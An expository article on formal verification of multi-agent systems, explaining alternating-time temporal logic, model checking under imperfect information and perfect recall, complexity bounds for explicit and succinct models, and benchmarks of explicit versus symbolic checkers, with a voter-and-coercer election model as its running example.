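# Verifying multi-agent systems by combining formal methods

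## Agents, strategies and what model checking decides

In a multi-agent system, several agents each choose actions, and their joint choices determine what happens next. Examples include electronic elections, teams of drones, factory robots and groups of programs built on language models. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that such a system behaves as its designers intended. Its best-known technique is model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed it in the early 1980s, and engineers have used it mostly on hardware designs.

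Model checking covers every behaviour of the model, which testing cannot do. But the number of global states it must cover grows exponentially as a designer adds components or variables, an effect known as state explosion. One response is combined verification, which uses two or more verification methods on one system so that their results support one claim.

There is no settled definition of an agent. In *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Penczek treat the concept mainly as a way of seeing and describing things, so a person with a paper ballot can count as an agent, as well as a piece of software.

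### A voter and a coercer

*E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025), a dissertation on verifying strategic abilities, uses a very small election as its running example. A voter chooses candidate 1 or candidate 2. When she leaves the polling station, she either gives a coercer proof of her vote, such as a certified receipt or a phone picture of the ballot, or refuses. The coercer then either punishes her or does not.

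The standard model for such a situation is a concurrent game structure. It has a finite set of agents, a set of states, and a list of the basic propositions that are true in each state. For every agent and every state there is a nonempty set of available actions. A transition function takes a state and a joint action, meaning one action from each agent, and returns the next state. In the voting model the propositions are vote1, vote2 and pun (the coercer has punished the voter), and the states and transitions look like this:

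| State | What has happened | Who chooses | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | voter | voted 1, or voted 2 |
| voted 1 | vote for candidate 1 | voter | 1 shown, or 1 hidden |
| voted 2 | vote for candidate 2 | voter | 2 shown, or 2 hidden |
| 1 shown | vote for 1, proof handed over | coercer | punished, or no change |
| 1 hidden | vote for 1, proof refused | coercer | punished, or no change |
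| 2 shown | vote for 2, proof handed over | coercer | punished, or no change |
| 2 hidden | vote for 2, proof refused | coercer | punished, or no change |
| four punished states, one for each of the four rows before | as there, plus punishment | nobody | no change |

That makes eleven states and eighteen transitions. Only one agent has a real choice at any moment here, so the other agent's entry in the joint action is a placeholder. In other models both entries often matter, as in Jamroga and Penczek's example of two equally strong robots pushing a carriage round a ring of three positions from opposite sides. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays put, and if only one pushes, it moves. Neither robot can bring the carriage to a chosen position by itself, though each can keep it away from one.

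A full list of states like the table is an explicit model. A succinct model is a short description, such as program text or Boolean formulas, from which a tool can generate the states, possibly exponentially many. In *STV+AGR* (2022), Kurpiewski, Łukasz Mikulski and Wojciech Jamroga write a version of the voting scenario as a succinct model. Each voter has three variables of her own: the vote she cast, the value she reported to the coercer (or a mark showing that she declined to report one), and whether she was punished. The coercer can read the reported value but not the vote.

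### From good runs to abilities

A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by some joint action. Four temporal operators describe runs. Xp means that p holds in the next state, Fp that p holds now or later, and Gp that p holds now and at every later point. p U q, read "p until q", means that q holds at some point and p holds at every point before it. For example, X vote2, F pun and G¬vote1 are all true on the run in which the voter chooses candidate 2, refuses to give proof and is punished. ¬pun U vote2 is also true on that run, because she votes before she is punished.

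The older temporal logics attach one of two prefixes to such a description, E for "on some run" or A for "on all runs". That suits a closed system, whose behaviour depends on nothing outside it. Once several parties make choices, the designer usually wants to know who can bring the result about. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic for expressing this. Its central formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that coalition A has a strategy that guarantees ψ whatever the others do. A strategy here is a plan that specifies an action for every situation that could arise. Plain ATL allows one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, and its extension ATL* allows arbitrary combinations.

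With v for the voter and c for the coercer, the goal "no punishment, ever" separates the four claims:

| Formula | In words | In the start state |
|---|---|---|
| E G¬pun | on some run there is no punishment | true |
| A G¬pun | on no run is there punishment | false |
| ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G¬pun | the coercer can guarantee that there is none | true |
| ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G¬pun | the voter can guarantee that there is none | false |

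The existence of a good run does not protect the voter, because that run depends on the coercer's goodwill. Requiring all runs to be good is too strict, because the requirement fails whenever any agent could misbehave, even if that agent wants the good result and can secure it. Alur and colleagues point out that both older prefixes are extreme cases of the new one: "some run" is what all the agents can achieve together, and "all runs" is what the empty coalition can guarantee.

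They also give a practical example, a protocol that keeps the memory caches of several processors consistent. The engineers wanted to rule out a state in which one processor is permanently locked out of a memory cell. Their formula, in an older logic, required only that a run on which the processor reads and writes always remain possible. That can hold even if the other processors can block it forever. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

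Kurpiewski evaluates two ATL formulas on the voting model. The first is

⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(¬vote1 → pun)

Read aloud: the coercer has a strategy which guarantees that, sooner or later, the voter has either voted for candidate 1 or suffered punishment. This is true in the start state. The coercer refrains in "1 shown" and punishes in "1 hidden", "2 shown" and "2 hidden". The second formula is

⟨⟨v⟩⟩G(¬pun ∧ ¬vote1)

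or: the voter has a strategy which guarantees that she never votes for candidate 1 and never suffers punishment. This is false, and the first formula is the reason. If she had such a strategy, the two agents could each follow their own, and the resulting run would have to satisfy two contradictory descriptions.

Both verdicts apply only to the model. Kurpiewski assumes that the coercer finds the proof believable, so none of the eleven states represents a voter who forges a picture of her ballot. A model checker does not detect such omissions.

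### What the coercer cannot see

So far the coercer has been treated as if he could see the vote, but in Kurpiewski's model he learns it only if the voter proves it to him. The model gives each agent an indistinguishability relation, which links the states that look the same to that agent. The coercer has imperfect information because he cannot tell "voted 1" from "voted 2", or "1 hidden" from "2 hidden". An agent must have the same actions available in states it cannot tell apart, since otherwise it could use the available actions to distinguish them.

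An agent can act only on what it knows, so only uniform strategies count, meaning those that prescribe the same action wherever the agent has the same information. The coercer's strategy for the first formula is uniform because it prescribes punishment in both hidden states, which he cannot tell apart. He can follow it without knowing which state he is in, but this means he also punishes a voter who obeyed and did not show him her receipt.

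Suppose he wants to be more exact, and to punish the voter if and only if she disobeys. In ATL* that goal is

⟨⟨c⟩⟩(F(vote1 ∨ pun) ∧ G¬(vote1 ∧ pun))

The first half requires that a vote for candidate 2 eventually lead to punishment, and the second that a vote for candidate 1 never do. If the coercer can see the variable that holds the vote, the formula is true, because he can punish in "2 shown" and "2 hidden" and refrain in the other two states. If he can't see it, the formula is false, because a uniform strategy must use the same action in both hidden states. He can only punish, which harms an obedient voter who refused to give proof, or refrain, which lets a disobedient one escape. The voter can always bring about a hidden state by refusing to give proof. The available actions and transitions are the same in both cases, and only what the coercer can observe differs.

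*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) describes the full-information reading of such a formula as what a coalition might bring about "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". The distinction between luck and knowledge also affects which starting states a strategy has to cover. Suppose the voter has in fact chosen candidate 2 and refused to give proof. The plan "punish whoever refuses" then happens to punish the right person, which is enough under the "objective" reading of ability. Under the "subjective" reading, which Kurpiewski adopts, a strategy must succeed from every state the agent considers possible, so that the agent knows it will work. The two readings agree on the formulas evaluated here, since every agent can recognise the start state.

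An agent's memory is separate from what it can observe. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, while a perfect-recall strategy may depend on the whole history so far. Under perfect recall, uniformity applies to histories. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) defines two histories as indistinguishable for an agent if they have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step.

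Recall would not help the selective coercer, because the history that leads to "1 hidden" and the one that leads to "2 hidden" look the same to him at every step. It would help in a model where he glimpses the receipt and decides later, in a state that no longer shows what was on it. A modeller can often avoid the need for recall by storing the relevant past in the state. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting* (2022) defends memoryless strategies for voting protocols on that ground, and notes that extra variables can supply any fixed depth of memory. The choice also greatly affects how hard model checking is, since no algorithm can answer the question for every model when imperfect information is combined with perfect recall.

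### Labelling states backwards

With full information, the check is simple. The program works through the formula from the inside out and labels each state with the subformulas that are true in it. To find the states that satisfy ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp, it starts with the states where p holds. It then adds every state in which coalition A has actions that force the next state into the set, whatever the others choose. It repeats this step until no new states are added. The resulting set is a fixpoint of the step and contains exactly the states where the formula is true.

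For ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F(¬vote1 → pun), the computation begins with the set of three unpunished states with a vote for candidate 1 and all four punished states. Round one adds "2 shown" and "2 hidden", because the coercer can punish in either. Round two adds "voted 2", because both of the voter's moves there lead into the set. Round three adds "start" for the same reason. The set now contains all eleven states, so the formula is true in the start state.

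For G, the program starts with the states that satisfy ¬pun ∧ ¬vote1, namely "start", "voted 2", "2 shown" and "2 hidden", and removes states from this set. The voter cannot stop the coercer from punishing her in "2 shown" or "2 hidden", so the program removes both. Then "voted 2" has no safe successor left, and after the program removes it, "start" has none either. The set is now empty, so ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G(¬pun ∧ ¬vote1) is false in every state.

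Alur and colleagues showed that for ATL with full information, the procedure takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. It also yields a winning strategy, since each added state comes with the action that justified adding it. That strategy is memoryless, so recall makes no difference to plain ATL under full information.

Backward labelling fails under imperfect information because it settles each state separately. It can assume that the coercer punishes in "2 hidden" and refrains in "1 hidden", whereas a uniform strategy must make the same choice in both. Jamroga and colleagues examined the obvious repair, which counts a step only if one action works in all the states that the agent cannot tell apart. On the voting model the repaired procedure again labels all eleven states, which is correct, but in general it can err in both directions.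 In some small models it reports an ability that no uniform strategy delivers, and in others it misses a strategy that exists. An exact checker therefore has to consider whole strategies, and their number grows far faster than the number of states.

### Other methods, and what counts as an answer

Several other methods need less computation but have other limitations. Runtime verification checks a formula on only the observed execution, using a program called a monitor that reads events as they occur. A monitor for G¬pun can report a violation as soon as the coercer punishes, but until then it can't reach a verdict because he could still punish later.

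Theorem proving establishes a property with a machine-checked logical proof instead of searching through states. One proof can cover any number of voters, though a person usually has to supply the main ideas. Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one, built so that certain answers also hold for the original. In an election with ten candidates, the smaller model may only need to distinguish the coercer's favourite from the other nine. Assume-guarantee reasoning verifies one component under stated assumptions about the rest, then checks that the rest satisfies them. Statistical checking simulates many random runs and estimates the probability that a property holds, with a stated margin of error. It scales well, but the sample can miss a rare bad run.

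These different kinds of methods can all be judged by whether they are sound and conclusive. A method is sound if its yes and no answers are correct. It is conclusive on an instance if it returns yes or no rather than "unknown".

The coercer example shows that a check can be sound without always being conclusive. Anything the coercer can guarantee with partial sight he could also guarantee with full sight. An analyst can therefore run the full-information check first, since it takes less computation. If it returns no, the answer for the real coercer is also no. If it returns yes, the real coercer might succeed only by guessing what he cannot see, so the check is sound only if the analyst reports "unknown". It is conclusive for ⟨⟨c⟩⟩X pun in the start state, because even a coercer with full sight cannot punish before the voter has voted, but inconclusive for the goal of punishing only disobedience.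 Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, since a program that returned "unknown" to every question would also be sound.

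## How hard the problem is in theory

Backward labelling settled the voting example in three rounds. Complexity theory describes how such work grows with the size of the input, and sorts problems into classes by the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a completeness result gives both an upper and a lower bound on difficulty. For strategic abilities, the class depends on what the agents can see and remember. It also differs greatly between explicit and succinct input models.

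### Explicit models

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time is at most some fixed power of the input size. Model checking ATL with full information (usually called perfect information in the literature) is P-complete on explicit models. Backward labelling shows that the problem is in P. For the lower bound, Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, point to graphs in which one player picks the next node at some nodes and an opponent picks it at the others. Deciding whether the first player can force a visit to a target node is P-complete, and it is a special case of checking ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp.

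Backward labelling fails under imperfect information, so the number of whole strategies matters. In the voting model, the coercer has a real choice in four states, which gives him 16 memoryless strategies, but only 8 of them are uniform. Imperfect information therefore makes the search harder, even though it leaves fewer strategies to consider.

The number of possible strategies quickly becomes too large to check one by one. An observation class is a group of states that look the same to an agent. An agent with 2 actions and 20 observation classes has 2^20 uniform memoryless strategies, about a million. Three such agents have 2^60 combinations of strategies, about 1.15 × 10^18, and a program that tested a billion of these per second would need more than 36 years to test them all.

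Testing a candidate strategy is quick. The program deletes every transition in which the coalition departs from the strategy, then checks whether all the remaining runs satisfy the goal. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here the strategy is the certificate, so checking a formula with one coalition operator in front of one temporal operator is in NP.

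ATL formulas can also nest, and they can deny an ability as well as assert one. The formula ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩F pun means that the voter can reach a point from which the coercer can no longer guarantee punishment. To evaluate it, a program must first find the states in which the coercer has no strategy, and nobody knows of a short certificate for the absence of a strategy. Model checking ATL with imperfect information and memoryless strategies is complete for Δ2P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may consult an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Jamroga and Dix settled this in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ^P_2-complete*, where they also withdrew an earlier statement of their own.

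Some papers give PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, for this case. This upper bound is correct, since PSPACE contains Δ2P, but it is not tight. The Δ2P bound also holds for some extensions of the logic. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators for what agents know and for granting or revoking their actions, and the problem stays Δ2P-complete.

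Model checking ATL* in the same setting is PSPACE-complete. Even after a strategy is fixed, checking that every remaining run satisfies an arbitrary temporal formula is itself PSPACE-complete. According to Bulling and colleagues, the standard method for this check takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the model. Specifications tend to be short, so the exponential time is often tolerable. The number of strategies is a bigger problem because it grows with the model.

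Memory can make model checking harder even when agents have full information. Malvone (2023) explains in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* that model checking ATL* with full information is PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies and 2EXPTIME-complete for perfect recall. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, where the exponent is itself exponential in the input size.

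All of these results measure the model by its number of transitions, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, and thirty agents have more than a billion. So although ATL model checking takes time linear in the number of transitions, that time may be exponential in the number of agents. *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* uses a finer measure, based on the numbers of states and agents. Under that measure, even one backward step is hard, because the program must find a joint action for the coalition that works against every joint action of the others. ATL is then complete for Δ3P, both with full information and with imperfect information and memoryless strategies. Δ3P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for questions of this form, which ask whether some choice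 works against every reply. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, by Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, also gives the exact complexity of full-information ATL when the number of agents is not fixed in advance.

### Imperfect information with perfect recall

Designers have good reason to want agents with memory. Bulling and colleagues revisit the two robots that push a carriage round a ring, and let each robot distinguish only some of the three positions. No memoryless strategy lets the robots bring the carriage to a chosen position and keep it there. The task is easy with recall, because one robot can push while the other waits for three steps, after which both know exactly where the carriage is and can take it to the chosen position.

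Model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Alur and colleagues announced this result in 2002, citing a personal communication from the computer scientist Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first full proof, which is based on Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts.

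Dima and Ţiplea turn any Turing machine into a finite game between three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition, and every state except an error state carries the label "ok". The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true in the start state exactly when the machine runs forever after starting on an empty tape. A model checker that handled every game of this kind would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof spreads the tape across many runs, because the game has finitely many states and no single run can hold an unlimited tape. Once agents 1 and 2 fix a strategy, agent 3 can still bring about at most n + 1 different runs of n steps. One of these runs stands for the left end of the tape, and agent 3 is still extending another. Each of the rest stands for one tape cell or for the separator between two neighbouring cells.

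Agent 3 determines which of these a run stands for. It emits signals in alternation, one that only agent 1 can see and then one that only agent 2 can see, and it stops when it likes. Afterwards neither of the others gets any further information, so each must rely on its memory of the signals it has seen. For agent 1, a cell looks the same as the separator to its right. For agent 2, a separator looks the same as the next cell. Suppose the machine is in state q on cell 1, and its rule is to replace the symbol a by a′, move right and enter state q′:

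| Run stands for | Signals seen by agent 1 | Signals seen by agent 2 | Before | Halfway | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | one | none | a, head here in state q | a′ | a′ |
| separator | one | one | empty | message "q to q′, right" | empty |
| cell 2 | two | one | b | b | b, head here in state q′ |

In the run for cell 1, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by playing the action that matches the machine's rule. Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the separator's, so it plays the same action there, and the message passes to the separator. Agent 2's only safe action in the separator's run is then to pass the message on. Agent 2 cannot tell that run from the one for cell 2, so it plays the same action there, and the head arrives in cell 2. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, agent 1 has no safe action and the coalition fails.

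Undecidability requires both partial views and memory. If agents 1 and 2 could see everything, they would not have to act alike in different runs, and the construction could not move the machine's head from one cell to the next. If they had no memory, they could not count signals, and they would have only finitely many strategies, which a program could test one by one. The coalition's winning strategy is easy to compute, since each agent just simulates the machine. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from how the two agents' partial views interact.

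### Restrictions that restore an answer

One way to regain decidability is to require hierarchical information, meaning that the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the one before. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove a general theorem that transfers decidability results for games to ATL\*. Their main example is games with hierarchical observation.

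The case of one agent playing against all the others shows why a hierarchy helps. The program can keep track of the set of states that the agent considers possible. A model with k states has at most 2^k such sets, so the program can treat the sets as the states of a larger game in which nothing relevant is hidden. With several agents in a hierarchy, the program has to repeat this construction for each level, so a decidable case can still take too much computation to solve in practice.

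The restriction excludes any coalition in which two members each know something that the other does not. Such pairs include agents 1 and 2 in the Turing machine game, two drones with separate cameras, and two voters who plan together but each know only their own ballot.

The other well-known restriction is to make all actions public. Agents may start with private information, such as a hand of cards, but everyone sees every later move. Each agent is then uncertain only about how the game started, and that uncertainty can only shrink. In the Turing machine game, everyone would see the choices by which agent 3 selects a cell. The restriction suits open auctions and card games with open play, but not the voting example, because casting a secret ballot is a hidden action.

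### Succinct models

Model checkers usually read succinct models, in which n Boolean variables can generate 2^n states. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) gave the first exact results for ATL with such input. It used a cut-down version of the input language of MOCHA, an early model checker for ATL. Each agent is a module that controls some of the variables, and its possible moves are commands of the form "if this condition holds, these assignments are allowed".

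For this input, ATL with full information is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The upper bound holds because a program can write out the exponentially large model and label it backwards. For the lower bound, van der Hoek and colleagues encode a two-player game already known to be EXP-complete. The players take turns, each may change one of her own variables per turn, and a player wins if her move makes a given formula true. The encoding uses one module for each player and a third that tracks whose turn it is. The problem is therefore EXP-complete with only three agents, so capping the number of agents at three or more does not make it easier.

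The problem is easier for simpler formulas, but still hard. Checking formulas of Coalition Logic, the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X, is PSPACE-complete on the same input. Even checking whether a formula with no temporal or coalition operators holds in all initial states is complete for co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short certificate.

van der Hoek and colleagues also translate each program into an ATL formula of polynomial size that describes its behaviour. Checking a property then amounts to proving that the description implies the property. Model checking ATL on succinct input is thus in the same complexity class as theorem proving for ATL, which weakens the usual argument that model checking is the cheaper of the two.

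Under imperfect information, an agent can have a very large number of strategies, and each strategy can itself be very large. If an agent observes n Boolean variables, it has 2^n observation classes, and with two actions it has 2^(2^n) uniform memoryless strategies. For n = 5 that is 2^32, about four billion. For n = 10 it is 2^1024, which has 309 digits. Writing one strategy as a table takes 2^n entries, about a billion for n = 30.

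*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, October 2026) gives the exact class for this case. On succinct input, model checking is P^NEXP-complete for both ATL and ATL* with imperfect information and memoryless strategies. P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for NEXP questions. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which a certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. The input in the paper consists of Boolean formulas. The languages of practical tools translate naturally into this form, including that of MCMAS, a leading model checker for multi-agent systems.

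This corrects a result from 2015. Huang, Chen and Su, in *The Complexity of Model Checking Succinct Multiagent Systems*, had put both logics in NEXP and claimed completeness for that class. According to He and colleagues, both halves of the argument fail:

- The lower bound used a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xf. When a strategy only has to work from the actual state, such a formula depends on nothing beyond the coalition's next action, and checking it is only PSPACE-complete.
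- The upper bound rested on an exponential-time procedure that alternates polynomially often between "there is a choice" and "for all choices". Such a procedure places a problem in a class called AEXP(poly), which is not known to equal NEXP.

Negation gives another reason to doubt the old bound. Putting ¬ in front of an ATL formula swaps the "yes" and "no" answers, so if the problem were NEXP-complete, "no" answers to NEXP questions would have the same kind of certificates as "yes" answers. Nobody has shown that. Corrections are fairly common in this literature. The survey by Bulling and colleagues now opens with an erratum that withdraws two of its theorems, so complexity bounds are worth checking against recent work before use.

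The new hardness proof starts from the fact that a uniform strategy can encode a Boolean function. If an agent sees the variables y1 and y3 and then plays "true" or "false", its strategy is a truth table for a function of y1 and y3. A coalition of such agents can therefore win against opponents who choose the y values if and only if suitable functions exist. Finding such functions is a typical NEXP problem.

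To get from NEXP to P^NEXP, He and colleagues use a problem that consists of a chain of such questions. It starts with a condition on the bits x1 to xw, which holds if suitable functions exist. The problem is to decide whether the last bit string in dictionary order that satisfies the condition ends in 1. An algorithm can settle the bits from left to right, first finding out whether x1 can be 1, then whether x2 can be 1 given the value of x1, and so on. Each of these is a NEXP question that depends on the earlier answers.

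The game has one stage for each bit. At stage i, the coalition tries to show that bit i is 1. It states values for the earlier bits and proposes values for the later ones. A challenger then either tests the proposal or disputes one of the earlier values. Suppose the correct string is 101 and the game is at stage 3, where the coalition has stated 1 and 0 for the first two bits:

- If the challenger disputes the 1, play moves to stage 1, and the coalition has to justify that bit with suitable functions.
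- If the challenger disputes the 0, the coalition should be unable to win from stage 2. The ATL formula checks this with a nested ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which is true only if no winning strategy exists there.

There are as many levels of nesting as bits, but each level contains the next only once, so the formula stays short. The NEXP classification did not allow for this use of nested denials.

The proof above works under the objective reading of ability. Under the subjective reading, one strategy has to cover every state the coalition's members consider possible, and there may be exponentially many such states when the input is succinct. He and colleagues show that this makes checking even one-step formulas P^NEXP-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete under the objective reading.

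They also classify epistemic strategy logic, whose formulas can quantify over strategies as variables and express what agents know. This allows arbitrary patterns of quantification, such as "there is a strategy for a such that for every strategy of b there is one for c". On succinct input the logic is AEXP(poly)-complete, even without the knowledge operators.

| Logic and setting | Explicit input | Succinct input |
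|---|---|---|
| One-step ATL, full information | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, full information | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| One-step ATL, imperfect information, memoryless, subjective | between NP and Δ2P | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information, memoryless | Δ2P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL*, imperfect information, memoryless | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Epistemic strategy logic, imperfect information, memoryless | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
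| ATL and ATL*, imperfect information, perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

The last entry on the right follows from the one beside it, because any explicit model can be written as a succinct description. The table also shows that ATL and ATL* are in the same complexity class on succinct input. Under imperfect information, MCMAS supports only ATL, and He and colleagues suggest that support for ATL* may be worth reconsidering.

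### What the bounds establish

Undecidability does not depend on any unproved assumption. Neither does the claim that EXP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because EXP is known to be strictly larger than P. This claim applies to every entry from EXP upwards, which is why van der Hoek and colleagues can call the succinct problem "provably intractable".

The bounds for explicit models are weaker. If P equalled NP, Δ2P would also equal P, and memoryless ATL with imperfect information would have a polynomial-time algorithm on explicit models. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. PSPACE-hardness is slightly more robust, because P could equal NP and still be smaller than PSPACE.

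The same assumption affects how much of the difficulty can be attributed to imperfect information. On succinct input, ATL is intractable even with perfect information. Imperfect information appears to raise the complexity from EXP to P^NEXP, but these two classes would also coincide if P equalled NP. For memoryless agents, then, the difficulty added by imperfect information rests on unproved assumptions in both columns, whereas the difficulty added by succinct input is proved.

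A worst-case bound applies to a whole family of inputs and means that some of them are hard for every algorithm. The inputs in these proofs are artificial, built to encode Turing machine tapes and chains of logical questions. A real protocol may look quite different, with a hundred interchangeable voters and a coercer who sees very little. *Easy Yet Hard*, an overview of such results for temporal and strategic logics, says that they are "often far from the 'practical' complexity" that users meet, and that results for the same problem can change with how the input is set up. A bound also doesn't give the running time for an election with ten voters, which has to be measured.

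Many individual cases can be solved even when the general problem is undecidable. For example, the eleven-state voting model is an instance of an undecidable problem if the coercer remembers everything, but anyone can solve it by hand. An agent with perfect recall can ignore its memory, so any uniform memoryless strategy a checker finds also works for agents with recall. Malvone reports that restricting agents to short lists of rules, known as natural strategies, keeps the explicit problem within PSPACE even with recall.

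## What happens when one method is used alone

Researchers time model checkers on systems of increasing size, which they usually report as the number of global states. If each of n agents can be in k local states, the system has up to k^n global states. Ten agents with five local states each have up to 9,765,625, and twenty have up to about 95 trillion.

The true number is often lower, because agents constrain one another. The dining cryptographers protocol is a standard test case. A group of cryptographers wants to find out whether one of them or their employer paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid if one did. Each tosses a coin, shows it to one neighbour, and announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. If an odd number of them announce "different", one of the cryptographers paid.

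In *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge*, He and Liu (2020) ran the model checker MCMAS on this protocol and counted 45,056 reachable states for ten cryptographers and about 88 million for twenty. The counts fit the formula (n + 1) × 2^(n+2), so each extra cryptographer slightly more than doubles the number of states. An explicit checker stores each state separately, so at 100 bytes per state, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold the model for twenty cryptographers but not for twenty-one.

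### Storing sets instead of single states

A symbolic checker writes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by one Boolean function, which is true for exactly the states in the set. It usually stores this function as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart in which each node tests one bit and every path ends in "yes" or "no". All paths test the bits in the same order, and the checker merges identical parts.

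Suppose twenty voters each cast a one-bit vote and report one bit to a coercer. Everyone reports truthfully in more than a million of the possible states. The diagram needs 62 nodes to represent this set if it tests each voter's report directly after her vote, because it can compare one pair at a time. Testing all the votes before the reports takes 3,145,727 nodes, because every combination of votes needs its own branch. For n voters, the sizes are 3n + 2 and 3 × 2^n − 1.

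The transitions also form a diagram, over the bits of the current and next states. One round of backward labelling then takes a few operations on diagrams, however many states the sets contain. The computation needed depends on the size of the diagrams, which can grow even when the number of states falls. In He and Liu's example, three agents each make one move. If the agents move independently, there are 8 reachable states and the diagram has 11 nodes. If they must move in a fixed sequence, there are only 4 reachable states, but the diagram has 17 nodes under the variable order their tool chose and 13 under one that follows the sequence.

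For some functions, every variable order gives an exponentially large diagram. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of a product of two n-bit numbers is one such function. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* reports that the diagram for a 16-bit multiplier has 40,563,945 nodes and grows 2.86-fold with each additional bit. A model in which bidders multiply prices by quantities can have this problem. A computation can also start with small diagrams and produce very large ones along the way. *Single Family Algebra Operation on BDDs and ZDDs Leads To Exponential Blow-Up* (2024) proves that a single operation on two families of sets can have an exponentially large result under every order.

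Bounded model checking encodes the question "is there a violation within m steps?" as one large propositional formula and passes it to a solver, instead of using decision diagrams. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes the bounded and diagram-based techniques as complementary, with the better choice depending on the scenario. Bounded search covers only the first m steps, so even if it finds no violation, one may still occur at step m + 1.

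None of these encodings reduces the number of uniform strategies, which is what makes imperfect information expensive.

### Explicit against symbolic checking in ATL\*AS

In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) built an explicit and a symbolic checker for the same logic, ATL\* on finite runs, and timed them on the same models. Two agents, A and B, share a counter, and at each step each of them increments it or waits. A state consists of the counter value and the step, so the size of the model depends on the counter's maximum C and the number of steps S. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F counter_max means that A can guarantee that the counter reaches C.

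Both programs translate the goal into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads a run and accepts it if the goal is met. They combine the automaton with the model, then repeatedly remove the states from which A cannot prevent a run from ending unaccepted. The explicit checker slowed down sharply beyond 100,000 states. Its largest instance, with C and S both 800 and nearly 500,000 states, took over 27 hours. The symbolic checker needed less than 1.5 hours for more than 3 million states, with C and S both 2,000.

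This benchmark suits a symbolic method unusually well because it enlarges the range of two numbers and never adds an agent. Doubling a counter's range adds one bit, so 3 million states fit into 22 bits, whereas a new agent brings its own variables, actions and interactions with the others. The sets of states are also very regular. If the counter stays at its maximum after reaching it, A can succeed exactly when there are at least as many steps left as increments still needed. A diagram can test that inequality with a few nodes per bit, while three million unrelated states would have no such short description. The experiment is good evidence that listing states is wasteful when a model is regular, but it doesn't show how the method would handle teams of ten or twenty agents.

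In a second experiment, the model stayed at about 1,000 states while the formula grew longer, requiring the coalition to reach counter values 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. Running time rose slowly up to eleven values and exponentially from twelve. At nineteen, all three programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources. Long formulas are rarer than large models, but here the formula alone prevented verification of a very small model.

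For infinite runs, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool, ATL\*AS, with MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of MCMAS for a richer logic of strategies. They tested both on a scheduler for processes that compete for one resource, where each process should have a strategy that ensures it never waits forever. With six processes, the model has only 257 states, but ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours. The researchers attribute the difference to ATL\*AS's smaller automata and its newer algorithm for solving the resulting game.

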